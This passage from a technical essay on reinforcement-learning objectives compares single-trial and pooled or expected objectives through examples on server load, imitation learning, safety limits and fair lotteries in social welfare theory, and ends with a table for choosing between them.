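**Medical treatment.** The record is usually one patient, so the designer should use J_1. A single-trial objective never requires randomizing, which fits the remark by Hayes and colleagues that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicines. The record covers more than one patient when patients share a scarce resource. If a ward has ten ventilators, the harm depends on how many patients need one at the same time, so a patient who doesn't need a ventilator offsets one who does.

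**A server fleet.** A server's load is the share of time it is busy, so its load over a day is an occupancy. Compare a fleet where every server has a load of 50% with one where each server's load is 10% or 90%, with equal probability. The average load is 50% in both, but the costs depend on different records:

- If electricity use rises in proportion to load, the bill is linear and the choice of objective doesn't matter.
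- If the supplier charges a penalty when the whole fleet exceeds a limit, the record is the fleet. With a thousand independent servers, the fleet's load rarely differs from 50% by more than 2.5 percentage points, so J_inf is a good approximation.
- If customers care about delay, the record is the server that runs their job. In a standard queueing model, a job takes 1/(1 − load) times as long as on an idle server. This factor is 2 at a load of 50% and 10 at 90%. In the uneven fleet, nine tenths of the jobs run on busy servers, and the average factor is 9.1.

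A company that cares about average delay therefore can't work it out from average load, even though it runs an enormous number of jobs.

**Exploration data.** If engineers will train one model on the data from fifty runs, the record is the pooled data set. In the two-door example with the shuttle, fifty independent coin-tossers produce a pooled entropy of about 0.683, compared with 0.500 for fifty shuttle trips. Sending 25 runs through each door raises it slightly, to 0.693. Scoring each run separately would rank the shuttle first, although it produces worse data. But a rescue robot searching a building today can't use what other robots might have seen, so its record is one run.

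Mutti and colleagues give two practical reasons for working with a handful of trials even when feedback is available after each one: averaging makes the feedback less noisy, and updating less often saves computation. Both reasons are about training, so they don't show that the goal itself concerns a handful of trials.

**A safety limit.** Suppose a reservoir policy leaves the lake two meters too high in half the years and two meters too low in the rest. The average level is right, so a utility of the average level gives the policy a perfect score, even though the town floods in the high years and the low years don't undo the damage. Hayes and colleagues would exclude any randomized policy that might open the dam gates and drain the reservoir, however good its other outcomes.

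J_1 does not guarantee that every episode stays within such a limit, because it is an average over episodes. Mutti and colleagues write that a self-driving car has to maximize utility in every trial to keep its passengers safe. Under J_1, however, a policy that rarely crashes can score higher than one that never does, if its faster journeys add enough utility the rest of the time. A designer who cannot allow any episode to break the limit has to impose it on every episode, whereas a limit on the average suits harms that build up across episodes, such as pollution in the lake.

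### Many copies of one system

A company that deploys many copies of a system may have to consider several records at once. Suppose a navigation program guides ten thousand cars to a city with two access roads. Whether a passenger gets hurt depends on that passenger's trip, so safety calls for J_1. Congestion depends on how many cars take each road, so it calls for a pooled objective. A program that plans each trip in isolation may send every car down the slightly shorter road and cause a traffic jam. To avoid this, the program has to pick each car's road at random or divide the cars between the roads.

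Pooling many copies brings J_n close to J_inf only if the copies' outcomes are independent. A thousand copies of a trading program in the same market all face the same crash. Mutti and colleagues use a financial market as their example of a single trial, and running many copies in that market is still close to a single trial.

This effect is easy to calculate for the utility −Σ d(s)². With independent copies, the Jensen gap is V/n, where V is the summed variance of one episode's shares. If the shares of any two copies have correlation ρ, the gap is

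V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

and it can't fall below ρV. In the two-door example, V is 1/2. With a thousand independent coin-tossers the gap is 0.0005, but with a correlation of 0.2 it is 0.1004. If all the agents follow the same coin toss, they all go through the same door, and the gap stays at 0.5 for any number of copies.

### Experts who disagree

Mutti and colleagues argue that imitation is a finite-trials problem in practice. Engineers may train a robot to imitate people over a huge number of simulated runs, but they want it to imitate well in the few runs it gets in the physical world. The argument sounds right, since people will see those few runs rather than the average, though it can fail when the experts differ from one another.

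Suppose half of the experts go through door A and half through door B, so the target occupancy is (1/2, 1/2). The agent minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its occupancy from the target. Every episode is spent behind one door, and its divergence is

1 × ln(1 / (1/2)) = ln 2

whichever door the agent takes. The single-trial divergence is therefore ln 2 for every policy, including one that always takes A. Under the expected-occupancy objective, an agent that takes A with probability p has a divergence of ln 2 minus the entropy of (p, 1 − p). This is 0 at p = 1/2 and positive everywhere else, so the faithful even split is the only best policy.

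If 70% of the experts choose A, an episode that takes A has a divergence of 0.357, and one that takes B has a divergence of 1.204. The best single-trial policy therefore always takes A, even though 30% of the experts choose B. The best expected-occupancy policy takes A 70% of the time, as the experts do.

When the shuttle is available and the experts are evenly split, the single-trial objective favors behavior that no expert showed. The shuttle's occupancy of (4/5, 1/5) has a divergence of 0.193, which is better than the ln 2, or 0.693, of each expert episode. The same thing can happen on a road where half the drivers stay in the left lane and half in the right. A car that changes lanes halfway through the trip matches the drivers' average lane use, even though none of them changes lanes.

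In the imitation experiment by Mutti and colleagues, the agent can move between the two states, so it can match the expert's shares of one third and two thirds exactly in every episode. This is faithful imitation if the expert also divides every episode this way. But if the expert stays in one state for a third of the demonstrations and in the other for the rest, the agent's episodes match none of the demonstrations. The target occupancy is the same in both cases, so J_1 and J_inf are too.

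A designer can test a single-trial objective that targets the demonstrations' average by scoring each demonstration against that average. If the demonstrations score badly, the objective is wrong. The right replacement depends on the purpose. A traffic simulator needs the right mix of drivers, so the designer should match the distribution of whole episodes, as Lazzati and Metelli do for returns. If a delivery robot only needs to behave like some competent person, the designer can score each episode by its distance from the nearest demonstration. Under that score, both doors are equally good, and so is any mixture of them.

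### Fair lotteries

So far, the usual rule has failed by recommending SER for policies with many uses. With a fair lottery, the policy runs once, but the average may still be what matters. The standard example comes from the economist Peter Diamond (1967) and is retold in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992). A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

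This is the two-door example with people in place of rooms. Treat each citizen as an objective, and let social welfare be the smaller of the two utilities. Giving the good to A produces (1, 0), and the coin toss produces (1, 0) or (0, 1). Under ESR both options score 0, because one citizen always gets nothing. Under SER, giving the good to A scores 0 and the coin toss scores 1/2.

Diamond was criticizing a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that every person and society as a whole obey the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Because this sum is linear, tossing a coin between equal claimants is no better than choosing one of them outright. Diamond objected to imposing the independence axiom on society.

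One of the two arguments in Harsanyi's 1975 reply was that if a coin toss is fair, the government should want to toss again after seeing the result, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer as Machina did for individuals: once A has won a fair toss, the two citizens no longer have equal claims. Their example is a coin toss for one unit of health, followed by a division of two units of money. The unit of health is worth 10 to either person, while zero, one and two units of money are worth 0, 2 and 3. Welfare is the product of the two people's utilities.

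| Division of the money | Winner and loser | Expected utility of each | Welfare of expected utilities | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 12 and 2 | 7 | 49 | 24 |
| Both units to the loser | 10 and 3 | 6.5 | 42.25 | 30 |

Before the toss, the best plan under the welfare of expected utilities is to split the money. If the government recomputes welfare after the toss, it gets 24 for splitting the money and 30 for giving it all to the loser, so it gives it all to the loser. To keep to its plan, it has to add to each person's utility what that person would have received if the coin had landed the other way. Splitting the money then scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196, and giving it all to the loser scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180.

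Each criterion has a drawback in this example. Before the toss, both people would choose to split the money because each would expect 7 instead of 6.5, but maximizing expected welfare overrides this shared preference. Splitting the money leaves the loser with 2 to live on instead of 3, and their earlier chance of winning adds nothing to that.

Harsanyi also argued that nature already randomizes. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that gives people their talents and circumstances. Epstein and Segal reply that they favor a coin toss only where society is otherwise indifferent between the two outcomes. If nature has already given everyone an equal chance, another toss may add nothing or reduce welfare. For example, a clinic with one free appointment can give it to whoever arrives first if the order of arrival is pure luck. If people with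 cars usually arrive first, the order of arrival isn't a fair lottery. SER already accounts for nature's randomization because expected returns include the environment's randomness as well as the policy's.

Epstein and Segal also derive the form social welfare must take if fair lotteries have value. They consider cases where society is indifferent between two options but some people prefer one and some the other. In these cases, they assume that an even chance of each option is strictly better than either, and that probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 are as good as 2/3 and 1/3. Together with standard conditions, these assumptions make welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as their product. This fits the formula G(E[F(R)]) of Kim and colleagues, with people's own utilities as F and social welfare as G.

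The dispute depends on whether a fair chance is worth something to a person who ends up with nothing, so mathematics can't settle it. Epstein and Segal quote an American judge who thought a fair chance did have value. After an 1841 shipwreck, a sailor named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge said the crew should have drawn lots, partly to prevent favoritism. A designer who agrees should apply the welfare function to expected utilities, even for a one-time decision.

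### Fairness before and after the draw

Economists call fairness "ex ante" if they judge it before the outcome of chance is known, and "ex post" if they judge it afterward. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) shows that the choice affects how much fairness a decision maker can achieve. In the paper's model, a decision maker divides one unit of a resource among n people. Each person's value for the resource becomes known in turn, and the decision maker has to fix that person's share before seeing the next value. The paper compares the result with that of a "prophet" who knows all the values in advance.

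Welfare depends on a parameter α. At α = 0, welfare is the average utility. At α = 1, it is the geometric mean of the utilities, and it approaches the lowest utility as α grows. The table shows the share of the prophet's welfare that the decision maker can guarantee when the probability distributions are known.

| α | Welfare of expected utilities | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | at least 0.193 |
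| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Above 1 | 1/2 | 1/n |

With ten people and α above 1, the guarantee is one half ex ante but only one tenth ex post. The ex post result is perfect at α = 1 because the geometric mean separates into a part that depends on the shares and a part that depends on the values, so equal shares are best whatever the values turn out to be. The ratios show that strong ex post concern for the worst-off person is hard to satisfy when decisions are irrevocable. They don't show which criterion is fairer, since each compares the decision maker with a prophet who pursues the same objective.

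"Ex post" has two meanings. Dütting and colleagues use it for expected welfare, which corresponds to J_1. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), which studies where to place a public facility, also averages over outcomes, comparing the largest expected cost to any person with the expected largest cost. In research on dividing goods, however, an ex post guarantee usually must hold in every possible outcome, which is a stronger requirement than a high J_1.

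*Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows how far apart ex ante fairness and a guarantee for every outcome can be. If a random draw assigns each arriving good to one of the recipients with equal probability, nobody expects to prefer another person's share, so the rule is exactly fair ex ante. But one person may receive everything. Randomizing can't improve a guarantee that has to hold in every outcome, because if a randomized rule achieves it, so does some deterministic rule. (This assumes that the sequence of goods doesn't react to the draws.)

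Some rules are fair in both senses, at least approximately. Suppose two people share two goods, worth 3 and 2 to each of them. If a coin toss decides who gets the better good and the other person gets the remaining one, each has an expected value of 2.5 and always receives something. Tossing a separate coin for each good gives the same expected value, but half the time one person gets both. The agent that seeks the unseen room follows a similar rule, since it picks the first room at random and then uses its memory to visit the other.

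Reinforcement learning researchers have not settled on one criterion. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) make a trained agent's results fairer by adjusting its action probabilities, without retraining it. They use a welfare function that gives the most weight to the worst-off user, and argue that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment.

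This guarantee covers only average treatment. Suppose the weights are 2 for the worse-off user and 1 for the better-off one. An agent that gives one unit of water to a random user in each episode has expected returns of (1/2, 1/2), and so does an agent that gives each user half a unit every time. Both therefore score 1.5, but expected welfare is 1 for the first agent and 1.5 for the second.

The method that Siddique and colleagues derive suits expected welfare better than it suits their stated objective, the welfare of expected returns. It applies the welfare function to the rewards accrued in the current episode, and they justify giving the agent memory by arguing that the best action depends on those rewards. That is true under ESR, but under SER memory never improves the best achievable score, so an agent that only had to maximize the welfare of expected returns would not need it.

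In repeated allocation, a designer has to decide how far back to count past allocations. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) contrasts judging fairness at one moment with counting the entire history, and proposes giving older allocations less weight. With a discount of 0.9 per day, an unpleasant shift from 30 days ago counts 4% as much as one from today. Discounting also keeps the totals from growing without bound. But a worker who did most of the night shifts last year may think those shifts should still count.

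The designer also has to know who receives the rewards. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes research that applies Nash welfare, which is based on the product of utilities, to the rewards from all rounds, with a different user in each round. Balancing rewards across rounds therefore balances them across people. If the same user came back every round, it would spread one person's rewards evenly over time, and a good round could make up for a bad one.

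### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose a news app has a million readers and its designer wants balanced coverage of two political parties. If the concern is that people who read about only one party become misinformed, the record is one reader's feed. Under J_inf, the app could get a perfect score by picking one of the parties at random for each reader, with equal probability, and showing that reader only coverage of that party.

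If the goal is instead to divide traffic evenly between two newspapers, the relevant record is that of all the readers together. J_1 would push every feed toward an even split, including the feeds of people who want to read only one of the papers. This wouldn't help the newspapers, because their traffic could be equal even if each reader kept a favorite.

The Jensen gap of π*, the policy that maximizes J_inf, limits the loss from using π* when J_1 is the right objective. It also limits the loss from the opposite mistake, using the policy π† that maximizes J_1 when J_inf is right, because

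J_inf(π†) ≥ J_1(π†) ≥ J_1(π*)

and therefore J_inf(π*) − J_inf(π†) ≤ J_inf(π*) − J_1(π*). With two doors and the shuttle, using the shuttle by mistake costs 0.193, well below the coin-tosser's gap of 0.693. If a simulation of π* shows only a small gap, the designer doesn't need to decide between the objectives.

A designer who can't tell which objective is right should also check whether one policy does well on both, as in the three rooms, where seeking the unseen room is optimal for either. Where no such policy exists, these questions help to identify the right objective:

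| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does each episode cause its own benefit or harm, whatever happens in the others? | Use J_1 or ESR, however many episodes there are. |
| Does something real combine the episodes, such as a data set, a road or a lake? | Use J_n, or J_inf if there are many independent episodes. |
| Do all copies of the system share the same luck? | Treat them as one episode or a few. |
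| Do the expert's demonstrations differ widely from their average? | Match the mix of episodes, not the average within each one. |
| Does a fair chance have value even to people who lose? | Apply welfare to expected utilities, even for a single decision. |
| Is there a limit that no episode may break? | Impose it on every episode. |
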